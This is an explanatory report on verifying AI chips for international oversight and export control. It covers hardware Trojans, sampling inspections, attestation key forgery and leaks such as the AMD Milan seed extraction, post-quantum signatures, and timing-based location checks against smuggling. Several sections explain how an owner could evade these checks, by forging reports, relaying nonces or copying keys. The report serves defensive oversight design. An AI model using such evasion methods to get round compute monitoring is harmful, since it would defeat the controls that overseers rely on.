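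Even if a chip's design is public, the factory may have made something different. A reproducible build can tie open source code to the hash a machine reports, but nobody can hash a finished chip in the same way. If a chip reports a hash of itself, the circuits that calculate the hash could also have been compromised.

Dorschel and colleagues altered Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses, so that it treats every program as if it had the highest level of permission. This took three cell swaps in a 65-nanometre layout and two in a 28-nanometre one. A reviewer reading the published Ibex design would find the permission check intact, and an inspector with images like those from the 2023 study would probably see nothing wrong either. The researchers tested the altered versions in simulation and used existing pictures of the cells, but did not manufacture the chips.

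They also found that designers can defend against this by avoiding the lookalike cells. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but the design would no longer contain a cell it could pass for. The designers of a guarantee processor could follow this rule from the start.

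An inspector also needs a trustworthy reference to compare the chip with. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by the blockchain infrastructure company Flashbots, treats this as a separate problem from examining the chip. Published designs usually describe a chip's logic, but a microscope shows only physical shapes, and the foundry often owns the drawings that connect the two and keeps them confidential. An agreement between states would therefore have to give inspectors the final layout of each signing chip as well as its source code.

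### Destroying a sample

Inspecting a chip under a microscope ruins it, so an overseer can only inspect a sample and infer the condition of the rest. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a workshop on securing blockchain systems, proposes shared quality assurance of this kind so that buyers don't have to rely on the manufacturer's honesty alone.

The number of chips inspectors need to destroy depends on where the tampering happened. A change to the foundry's layout appears in every chip made from it, so one good inspection may be enough. If the inspectors' type of microscope can't detect the change, examining more chips with it won't help.

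An attack during packaging or shipping can target just a few chips. Suppose an attacker alters ten accelerators out of 100,000. Destroying 300 at random would cost $9 million, at $30,000 each, and have a 3% chance of including any of the ten. Reaching a 95% chance would require destroying about 26,000 chips, worth nearly $800 million. For accelerators, random destruction works only against widespread tampering.

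Guarantee processors are better suited to destructive inspection. Petrie and Aarne's cost guess implies a price of at most $600 for the processor and its enclosure together. At that price, destroying 300 would cost $180,000. A sample of that size would still miss a handful of altered units, but an owner would need many altered units to hide a large training run.

The overseer has to choose the sample after delivery, or the manufacturer could set aside clean chips for inspection. Flashbots questions why anyone should believe a third party's report, so each side would probably want its own laboratory. The remaining chips need guarding or sealing until installation so that nobody replaces them.

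### Chips that the buyer configures

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a reconfigurable chip that leaves the factory as a grid of general-purpose circuits. The buyer loads a design that determines what the grid does. A foundry employee who wanted to sabotage the signature check would not know where on the chip it would be, and the buyer could put it in a different place on each unit.

A targeted Trojan is much harder to insert in an FPGA because the buyer loads the design after the chip is made. But some parts of an FPGA are fixed, including the circuits that load the design, and a Trojan there could alter the design or copy its secrets during loading. The buyer also usually relies on the manufacturer's software to turn the design into settings for the chip. FPGAs are too slow and inefficient to replace GPUs, but they may be adequate for a guarantee processor or a modified network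 card, which handles much less work.

A dishonest owner could also exploit reconfigurability by loading a different design after the inspectors leave. An overseer would have to control which designs the chip accepts, which means protecting another signing key.

### Processors that vote

The two sides could use processors from several suppliers that are unlikely to cooperate, instead of finding one trustworthy supplier. For example, an American, a Chinese and a European processor could each check the same record of a GPU's work and sign the result separately. The verifier would accept the report only if the signatures met an agreed rule.

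If each processor independently had a 10% chance of containing a back door that its supplier would use, the choice of rule would have these effects:

| Rule | Chance that suppliers could get a false report accepted | Chance that suppliers could block a true one |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of three must sign | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must sign | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The 10% is invented for the example, and the chances may be far from independent. All three suppliers might use the same design software, buy the same circuit block or send their layouts to the same foundry. Few companies can manufacture the most advanced chips, and the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concludes that the United States has fallen behind in making them. Older factories are more widespread, so voting processors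 that don't need the latest technology could come from separate supply chains.

Voting also doesn't keep the data secret, because each processor has to see the data it checks. A single dishonest processor might leak the developer's weights while signing accurate reports, so the developer would need to limit what each one can send out, for instance to a short signed result of fixed length. Voting also fails if all three processors receive their data through the same corrupted sensor, because they will agree on the same false answer. Cankaya and colleagues propose avoiding shared processors instead.

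### Checking designs with AI

Reviewing a design before manufacture is slow. According to the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), companies may spend 80% of their design effort on checking for mistakes, and AI adds to this work because it can produce new designs quickly. The report also calls for precise models of how an attacker might exploit each AI-influenced design step.

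AI can also help check hardware designs. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran an automated workflow on part of NVDLA, an AI accelerator design published by Nvidia. That part receives instructions that configure the rest of the accelerator. The AI system listed what needed protecting, worked out how an attacker might reach it and wrote tests. In simulation, 30 of 31 test requests reached the accelerator's internal units without any check that the sender had permission. The other went to an unused address.

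This finding shows that AI can find a missing check in real hardware code and produce a test that a person can rerun. Hasan and colleagues don't present it as a vulnerability in real products, because a complete chip might block such requests earlier. They recommend accepting AI's findings only when simulation or formal proof supports them.

Formal proof uses mathematics to cover every possible input, including rare values that ordinary tests would almost never try. Ashrafi, Dunn and Roberts (2025), in *Analyzing Threats and Detecting Trojans Through Formal Analysis in a Semiconductor 3PIP*, propose using it on circuit designs bought from other companies. They first list the ways someone might attack a design, then use formal methods to check that its defences work and to detect Trojans. The proof covers only the rules someone thought to write down, so it can miss an attack that isn't on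 the list.

Making chip designs easier to check would help most when the designs are open. Nvidia doesn't publish the full design of its current GPUs, so an overseer would need access from Nvidia or would have to trust Nvidia's reported results. Checking the design also wouldn't detect a cell that somebody swapped later at the foundry.

### Who made the key?

Even if a chip passes all these checks and is exactly what its designers intended, its reports are only as trustworthy as the way it got its key. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists this dependence on the manufacturer as a serious limitation of current TEEs, alongside their weakness against physical attack. Gloria Z calls it the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept, because it ultimately means trusting a few companies, such as AMD, Intel and Nvidia.

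A forger inside a manufacturer has two options. If factory equipment creates the keys and loads them into the chips, the forger can keep copies. If the forger can use the system that signs device certificates, no chip is needed at all. The forger creates a private key x and a public key X on a laptop, and has the system certify that X belongs to a genuine chip. When a verifier sends a nonce n, the forger picks the measurement m of any approved program and signs

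H(m ‖ n)

with x. The signature matches X, the certificate leads back to the manufacturer's root and the nonce is fresh, so the verifier accepts a report from a chip that doesn't exist. This is the same result that TEE.fail's researchers achieved by stealing a key from a processor, but without an interposer or even a server.

A government could order a manufacturer to secretly keep copies of its chips' keys, which makes this a serious worry between rival states. Taking chips apart would not expose the copying, because even a perfect inspection could show only that a chip contains a key, not that no other copy exists.

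As a first precaution, each chip can generate its own private key and never release it. A physically unclonable function inside the chip would serve the same purpose. Either way, the factory has no list of private keys to steal. But the manufacturer could still guess the keys if the chip's random-number generator were weakened in the way Becker and colleagues described.

To guard against that, the chip could mix in random numbers from outside after delivery. If a is the chip's own secret, and b and c are random numbers from the developer and the overseer, the chip could derive its key from

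H(a ‖ b ‖ c)

A chip's key could be derived from a secret set during manufacturing and random data added later by the developer and the overseer. The manufacturer might know the first secret but would also need the data from the other two, who would not know the manufacturing secret. Caliptra already lets a chip's owner add random data after delivery to protect against leaks in the supply chain. For oversight, the overseer would have to contribute as well, because a developer working with the manufacturer could otherwise reconstruct the key.

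To guard against false certificates, an overseer could require manufacturers to publish every device certificate in a transparency log, then compare the log with the number of chips it knows about. If a manufacturer sold 100,000 chips and the log contains 100,003 certificates, the extra three need an explanation. A better defence is to record keys in person. Inspectors would connect to each chip as it arrived, send a nonce, and write down the public key that verifies the signed reply. The overseer would then refuse reports signed with any other key, whatever certificate came with it.

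In-person recording works only if inspectors know they are connected to the chip in front of them and not to a hidden device on the same cable. They must also visit every site and repeat the process whenever a technician replaces a part. At ten minutes per server, the first round for 12,500 servers would take about 2,100 hours, or one inspector's working year. That is a manageable workload for a treaty, and later reports would then depend on the manufacturer only for having built the chip honestly.

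Gloria Z also suggests involving more keys, so that trust in a report doesn't depend on one company's honesty. A report might need signatures from the GPU, the CPU and a guarantee processor, each using a key certified by a different organisation. A forger would then have to corrupt all three organisations, but the developer would have three sets of keys that could fail or expire.

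## What happens when a key leaks or its cryptography weakens?

An overseer can recover from a leaked attestation key if it learns of the leak and the damage is limited to one chip or one firmware version. This recovery isn't possible with AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, codenamed Milan. Researchers showed in 2026 that an owner can use software alone to extract the secret from which a Milan chip derives all its attestation keys. A weakness in a signature algorithm could do even more damage, because many devices have their algorithms or trusted public keys fixed in silicon.

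### Cancelling a key

A chipmaker can cancel a key by adding its certificate to a revocation list, a signed list of certificates that verifiers should stop accepting. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines the format of Intel's lists, and AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes an online service that supplies certificates and a revocation list.

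The revocation list helps only if the chipmaker knows which key leaked. An owner who extracts a key from its own server, as the memory-bus attacks allow, has good reason not to report it, unlike a bank that loses one. The overseer should also download the list directly from the chipmaker, since a prover could supply an outdated copy.

Reports dated before the theft also become hard to trust, because a thief can use the stolen key to sign a backdated report. If the overseer recorded when each report arrived, it can keep those that arrived before the theft and recheck the rest.

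A government could also order a chipmaker to revoke every chip in a rival country, which would make all of those chips' attestations fail. A treaty body would therefore probably want to keep its own revocation list and treat the manufacturer's as advisory.

### Security version numbers

More often, a firmware flaw could expose a key but none has leaked yet. The manufacturer fixes the flaw and raises the firmware's security version number, which tracks serious security fixes. Verifiers then refuse reports with a lower number. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, for example, lists a minimum of 29 for one firmware component on third-generation EPYC processors and 28 on the EPYC 8004 series.

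Relying on the firmware version in a report works only if the chip's owner can't falsify it. In early versions of AMD's SEV, a chip signed every report with the same key, whatever firmware it was running, and the version was just a field in the report. Researchers showed in 2019 that an owner could reinstall old firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to extract the key, and then sign reports that claimed the newest version.

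### A different key for each version

When AMD introduced SEV-SNP, it gave each chip a different key for each firmware version. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains that each certificate covers one physical processor combined with one set of firmware. The certificate leads back to one for the product family and then to AMD's root certificate.

Each chip stores a secret root seed s in fuses, which are tiny one-way switches in the silicon. When the chip powers on, its fixed start-up code hashes the seed repeatedly. Version numbers run from 0 to 255, and firmware with version number v receives

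k(v) = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(s)

where the superscript is the number of times the code applies the hash. Version 20 receives the seed after 235 hashes, version 19 after 236 and version 21 after 234. The start-up code then blocks later software from reading the seed.

Anyone who has k(20) can hash it once to get k(19), but nobody knows a practical way to get k(21), which would require finding an input that hashes to k(20). Suppose version 20 has a bug that lets the owner read k(20). AMD releases version 21, and the overseer stops accepting anything older. The owner can reinstall version 20 but will only get k(20) again, so nobody has to replace the chip.

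AMD deliberately lets machines compute the keys for older versions, so a machine with version 21 can still produce a version 20 report for a verifier that hasn't updated its rules. But an overseer that is slow to raise its minimum version stays exposed to the old flaws.

Milan repeats this process for the boot loader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode, each of which can be updated and has its own version number. When it passes a value from one layer to the next, it adds a fixed string of zeros before hashing so that the new value can't also serve as an older version's key in the previous layer. It derives the key that signs reports from the last value.

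TPMs have adopted a similar idea. Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) discusses TPM keys that work only with a particular firmware or security version.

Another approach, called DICE, derives the key from a hash of the firmware itself, so any change to the code changes the key. If AMD adopted it, a machine could no longer produce reports for older firmware versions, and AMD could no longer release several builds under one version number.

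Updating firmware does not permanently cancel a key tied to the old version. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, warns that a certificate tied to old firmware stops working after an update but works again if somebody reinstalls the old firmware. Cancelling it permanently still requires a revocation list or a minimum firmware version.

### When the seed escapes

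Someone who has the seed can compute the key for every version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet, so raising the minimum version to 21, or even to 200, makes no difference.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences did this on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, sold as the EPYC 7003 series. The attack combines two weaknesses and requires control of the server's firmware but no physical access.

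AMD had disclosed the first weakness in 2021. A flaw in how Milan loads encrypted firmware lets owners run their own code on the security processor, the part of the chip that signs attestation reports. AMD can't change the start-up code that contains the flaw, and Milan doesn't stop owners from reinstalling an old boot loader. AMD therefore changed how it distributed firmware and raised the version number. That was enough at the time, because an attacker who reinstalled the old boot loader received only the old version's key.

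The second weakness removed that protection. The hardware stopped software from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but not from writing to them. The researchers used this to recover the seed in two ways, and could then sign valid reports for any firmware version. Another team had extracted seeds from Milan's generation in 2021, but they did it by disturbing the chip's voltage, which usually means opening the server.

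AMD told the researchers in April 2026 that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's public notice from May, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), covers only the first weakness, which the company calls a legacy attack that is impossible on modern firmware. That response is reasonable for a company protecting its own servers, but it doesn't help an overseer, because the server's owner decides which firmware to install. AMD also can't easily call this attack out of scope, as it does attacks that use interposers, because this one needs only control of the firmware, and AMD has promoted SEV-SNP's protection against reinstalled old firmware.

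### Chips already in use

The researchers propose fixes, including write protection for the seed's fuses and a different way of deriving keys. These would mostly help future chips, because a chip already in use keeps the same start-up code and fuse hardware for life. A verifier can't tell from a report whether someone has extracted the seed. Both extraction methods permanently change some of the chip's fuses, so an inspector with the right tools might find a trace, but there seems to be no published test for this.

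The safest course is to stop accepting reports from Milan processors. According to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), each product has its own root certificate for VLEKs, so a verifier can reject one processor generation and still accept the others. A developer could run a one-server safety test on a newer machine at little cost. If an entire cluster depends on Milan processors, the overseer could let it keep running but trust its attestations no more than the owner's own statements.

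A verifier is most exposed if it accepts any genuine Milan chip instead of keeping a register of approved ones, because a forger could extract the seed from one second-hand server and use it to forge attestations anywhere.

Newer EPYC generations don't have the same loading flaw, because their start-up code also checks the firmware after decrypting it. However, the researchers tested the fuses only on Milan. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) discloses another flaw that could let somebody with physical access run code on the security processor in EPYC generations three to five. AMD released fixes even though it considers physical attacks out of scope. Before an overseer relies on those generations, somebody should check whether their seeds are properly write-protected.

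Unmitigated Risk reports that Intel had a similar loss in March 2026, when a researcher named Ermolov extracted an SGX root key from the fuses of Gemini Lake processors, and that Intel cannot patch the problem.

The remedy depends on how much a leak exposes:

| What the forger has | What they can sign | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's value for version 20 | That chip's reports for version 20 and older | Require version 21 |
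| One chip's root seed | That chip's reports for any version | Refuse that chip |
| The key that certifies a product family | Reports from chips that don't exist | Refuse the family, or accept only keys recorded in person |
| A way to break the signature algorithm | Anything signed with that algorithm | Move to another algorithm, if the hardware allows it |

### The algorithms in use

Manufacturers publish public keys in their certificates. If somebody found a practical way to calculate a private key from a public one, they could forge attestations without touching a chip.

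AMD signs Milan's attestation reports with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve algorithm, and its firmware with RSA. Intel's TDX quotes and the Nvidia H100's reports also use elliptic-curve signatures. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0* (2024) lists 2,048-bit RSA and several elliptic curves, including the Chinese standard SM2, for TPM identity keys.

In ECDSA, the private key is a number x and the public key is the point

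X = x · G

where G is a fixed point on the curve and x is the number of times to add it to itself. Calculating X from x is quick. With the usual 256-bit curves, the best published general method for going back takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on an ordinary computer. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do it quickly, and could break RSA too, but nobody is known to have built one.

The effect of a broken algorithm would depend on where a device uses it. If it protects the reports, a forger can sign false ones on a laptop. If it protects firmware updates, the device's owner can install their own firmware on a real chip, which will then sign anything that firmware sends it.

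Encrypted data is already at risk, because a spy can record it today and decrypt it years later. A developer that sends encrypted weights to a third party's data centre should account for this. The danger to signatures comes later. Ounsworth (2025), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, calls it "Trust-Now-Forge-Later", meaning that a manufacturer chooses which keys a device trusts and nobody can change them in the field. An overseer can protect its old records by keeping dated hashes of them, but a chip with a fixed firmware key would keep accepting forged updates.

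### The December 2026 findings

The risk of weakened cryptography became more pressing in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in particular products that a vendor could patch.

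The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They reported the findings to the US government first and say there is no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

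An overseer can't tell from the announcement whether the signatures in AMD's, Intel's or Nvidia's attestation chains are affected. It would be wrong to start rejecting attestations on that basis, but it would also be unwise to build a new verification scheme that can use only today's algorithms.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) gave similar advice on 2 December, urging operators of sensitive American systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that the agency singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because owners may be unable to update the algorithms and may have to replace the hardware. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA and two other government bodies also said recent AI advances "do not present an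 immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

### Post-quantum signatures

According to Stern (2026), the NSA's approved general-purpose signature algorithm is ML-DSA. Its security depends on the difficulty of problems involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For signing firmware, the NSA also approves LMS and XMSS, which rely only on hash functions.

These two use hash chains much like AMD's. Suppose a signer wants to sign a number d from 0 to 15. It picks two secrets, a and b, and publishes H¹⁵(a) and H¹⁵(b). To sign d, it reveals

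Hᵈ(a) and H¹⁵⁻ᵈ(b)

The verifier hashes the first value 15 − d more times and the second d more times, then compares the results with the published ones. If the signer signs 9, it reveals H⁹(a) and H⁶(b). A forger who wants to change the 9 to a 10 can hash H⁹(a) once more, but would also need H⁵(b), which requires reversing the hash. Changing it to an 8 would require reversing the hash to get H⁸(a).

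The signer must never use the same secrets twice. If it signs 4 after signing 9, it also reveals H⁴(a) and H¹¹(b), and a forger can combine these with the earlier values to sign any number from 4 to 9. Real schemes sign long hashes with many such chains, and group a large but limited number of one-time keys under one public key. The HSM that holds the key must record which one-time keys it has used. A regulator that restores an HSM from an old backup could reuse some by accident, so each backup module needs its own set.

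An LMS key can produce only a limited number of signatures, so it suits firmware, which manufacturers sign rarely, better than chip licences that are renewed often. A regulator that renewed licences for 100,000 GPUs every week would need 5.2 million signatures a year. The largest standard LMS key can produce 2²⁵ signatures, so it would last about six and a half years.

The lattice algorithms may have weaknesses of their own. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a Claude model helped find a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme not in production use. In late November Anthropic published further results about the mathematics behind ML-DSA, unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that an independent panel of cryptographers judged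 the attack far too weak to compromise the current standards and advised organisations to keep migrating at the highest security levels. For a root of trust that must last ten years, LMS or XMSS looks like the more cautious choice because both rely on hash functions rather than lattices.

### How far the change has reached

Few attestation products have switched to post-quantum algorithms, and certified HSMs that support them remain rare. The second version of Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design, includes circuits for ML-DSA, but it helps only once companies build it into their chips. It is unclear whether any AI accelerator on sale signs its attestation reports with a post-quantum algorithm. An overseer should ask the manufacturer about each generation, and ask separately about firmware signatures.

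American rules will add some pressure to adopt quantum-resistant algorithms. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that new commercial equipment for national security systems must support them from 2027, and that by 2030 agencies will phase out older equipment that can't. Most AI data centres aren't national security systems, but their suppliers often sell to both markets.

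The change will still be slow. In slides published by the National Cryptologic Foundation, the NSA advises moving hardware roots of trust earlier than other systems, because they must stay secure for the life of the hardware and many need a decade of lead time. AI chips bought now with older algorithms could still be running in the early 2030s.

The NSA also asks for cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without replacing the system. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the requirements, which include spare processing power and memory for future algorithms. These are easy to provide in a server but hard to provide in a very small circuit. Ansari describes Petrie's chip-metering design, in which each security block would check ECDSA signatures using public keys stored in memory that nobody can change after manufacture.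 An ML-DSA signature at the level the NSA requires is 4,627 bytes, or about 37,000 bits, and on-chip memory normally uses six transistors per bit. Unless a block processed the signature in pieces, it would need about 222,000 transistors to hold it, more than five times the block's budget of 40,000.

Existing chips could get partial protection. While ECDSA remains sound, a manufacturer could issue firmware that creates an ML-DSA key inside the chip and signs its public half with the old key. The overseer would record the new key and use it from then on. Someone who later broke ECDSA could not directly forge reports under the recorded key. But if the chip's fixed start-up code still checked firmware with a broken algorithm, the owner could install its own firmware and take the new key. The overseer would also have to stop accepting the old signatures once the new ones worked, because a forger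 could otherwise use whichever was weaker.

### Updating the root

Milan has the weaknesses of both kinds of root. Its start-up code is permanent, so AMD can't remove the loading flaw. But Milan also has an undocumented option to replace the fingerprint of AMD's trusted public key, and one of the researchers' two methods used this option to make the chip accept their own firmware. The same risk exists at a higher level, in AMD's microcode. AMD has acknowledged that some processors improperly checked the signatures on updates, so a local administrator could load malicious ones.

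A manufacturer could build two algorithms into the permanent code, perhaps LMS and ML-DSA, and require valid signatures under both. One-way fuses could later turn off a broken algorithm but couldn't add a new one. An attacker who gained control of the fuses could therefore weaken the check but couldn't install their own key. The permanent code would still have to be free of serious bugs, and if both algorithms failed, the owner would have to replace the hardware.

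Replacement would be much cheaper if the root were in a separate part, such as the guarantee processor. At the earlier price estimate, replacing 100,000 of these processors would cost up to $60 million, or about 2% of the price of the GPUs. But a part that inspectors can replace is also easier for the owner to swap for a fake, so inspectors would have to seal each new one and record its key in person.

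## Can a chip's location be verified, and what does that add?

A chip's location can be verified roughly, as long as its signing key has never left the chip. A server at a known address can show that the chip is within a certain distance of it, often several hundred kilometres or more. That is enough to show that a GPU sold to Malaysia isn't in China, and the United States may soon require such checks on exported AI chips. It would be the first time a government used statements signed by AI chips on a large scale.

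The main reason to verify a chip's location is smuggling. American law restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (CSET and Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 there in 2024 and 2025. A chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. Epoch AI describes an American indictment that accuses employees of the server company Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a go-between, which sent servers on to China. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege the smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors.

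### Timing a reply

The method relies on "landmarks", which are trusted servers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce and sends it back, and the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip took t milliseconds, the chip's distance in kilometres is at most

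D = 200 × t / 2

A 10-millisecond round trip allows 5 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, this rules out China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. If the landmark is in Seoul, the same result does not rule out China, because Beijing and Shanghai are both less than 1,000 km away. The nearest part of the Chinese mainland is about 400 km from Seoul, so ruling out the mainland would require a reply within about 4 milliseconds.

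The check is coarse because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, gives the example of a message travelling 11,050 km from Moscow to New York instead of about 7,500 km. It also reports that messages between Seoul and Shanghai take about as long as messages between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times further away. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away.

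IAPS worked through two cases using real network timings and a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo replied quickly enough that it had to be within 933 km of the landmark, which rules out China. A chip resold to a company in Shanghai replied more slowly and could have been up to 4,848 km away, which would give an investigator a reason to ask questions.

Radio and laser links through air or space are faster than fibre. They carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, and a determined smuggler might use one. An overseer that wants a limit nobody can beat therefore has to use 300 in the formula instead of 200. The Tokyo chip could then be as far as 1,400 km from Osaka, which is just far enough to include Shanghai. IAPS estimates that with this stricter limit, more than half of the chips that are where their owners say they are might fail the location check.

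Closer landmarks solve much of this problem. If the landmark were in Tokyo and the reply took 1 millisecond, the chip would be within 150 km even at the higher speed. Failures would also come in groups, because all the chips in a data centre share its network connection. A site where 10,000 chips replied slowly would therefore need one investigation. Some smuggled shipments are about that large, Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*).

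### How an owner could cheat

An owner can always delay a chip's reply, but that only enlarges the area where the chip could be. IAPS cites a study in which added delays moved a machine's estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of going undetected. Delays can fool systems that estimate a machine's exact position, but they don't work if the overseer sets a time limit and treats any slower reply as no proof of location.

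Making a reply seem faster is harder. A smuggler could put a relay in Malaysia, but the relay can't sign the nonce, so it would have to forward the nonce to the real chip. If that chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from a landmark in Singapore, the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light. Leasing a private fibre line avoids the detours of the public internet, and IAPS estimates that a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Signals on a private line still can't travel faster than light does in fibre, but they could fool a system that assumes all traffic moves at ordinary internet speeds.

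Copying the GPU's signing key would be cheaper, if it is possible. An attacker could put the extracted key in a small computer near the landmark, and that computer would answer every challenge on time while the GPU ran in China. Nobody seems to have publicly extracted such a key from a current Nvidia data-centre GPU, though few people have published attempts.

The protocol's design could also expose the key. The time a chip takes to sign counts as travel time, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius. An engineer might therefore have the chip sign once to set up a shared secret, then use that secret for faster replies. If the server's ordinary software held the secret, the owner could copy it to a machine near the landmark without attacking the chip.

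Landmarks need protection too. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a machine's apparent position by about 700 km. If the overseer accepts a quick reply to any single landmark, an attacker would need to control only one. Requiring quick replies to at least two would be safer.

GPS is poorly suited to verifying a chip's location because its signals don't reliably reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes them.

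### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and released it generally in May 2026. Customers install an open-source program that sends data from their servers, such as power use and temperature, to a service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, and that on the newer two it also checks cryptographically that the GPUs are genuine and correctly configured.

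The tool was voluntary at first. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it a weak defence against smuggling, since a smuggler could decline to install it. In early November 2026, Nvidia made enrolment a condition of official partnership for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It went further on 30 November. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the tool to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery. It hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new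 strict guidelines attached*.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs with chip-signed reports. That is a large deployment, but only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI has counted worldwide. It is also less than a quarter of the estimated number of smuggled chips, and people who have smuggled chips have no reason to enrol them.

It is unclear how well the tool would resist an owner who lies. TRT World reports that Nvidia's method estimates a chip's position from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) describes the delay as one of several measurements that the program collects and the system then signs with a certificate built into the GPU. These could be different designs. If Nvidia's server times a signed reply to its own nonce, the owner can't shorten the delay. If the program on the owner's machine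 measures the delay and the GPU only signs the result, the owner could change the number before it is signed, and the signature would still be valid. Nvidia hasn't said exactly how it will check location during audits.

An overseer also needs a rule for chips that stop responding. At the 5% yearly failure rate assumed earlier, about 5,000 of 100,000 GPUs would break and stop responding each year, or about 14 a day. The owner would have to keep the dead GPUs for inspection, because otherwise smuggled chips could be reported as broken.

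### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced it in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, and a companion version later went into the Senate's annual defence bill (Mondaq, *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to include it in the final defence package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for the last half century.

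The act may not lead to signed location reports. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March version, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, compared with 180 days in the original bill. The mechanism could be a timed reply, but it could also be a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or unannounced, so owners could prepare for a visit. The objection is sound, because random selection makes a small number of inspections effective.

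Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that smuggling is already happening on a large scale and that existing enforcement misses it. In Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, calls chip smuggling a major threat to national security. The sponsors said from the start that the technology to verify a chip's location existed.

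The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". An earlier letter from the association and other industry groups asked for a review of feasibility and standards before any legislation. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Foster's account of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

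Verifying a chip's location now appears feasible. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, and Nvidia requires some customers to use a related tool. But there seems to have been no public trial in which skilled attackers with physical access to the chips tried to fake their location.

### What it would cost

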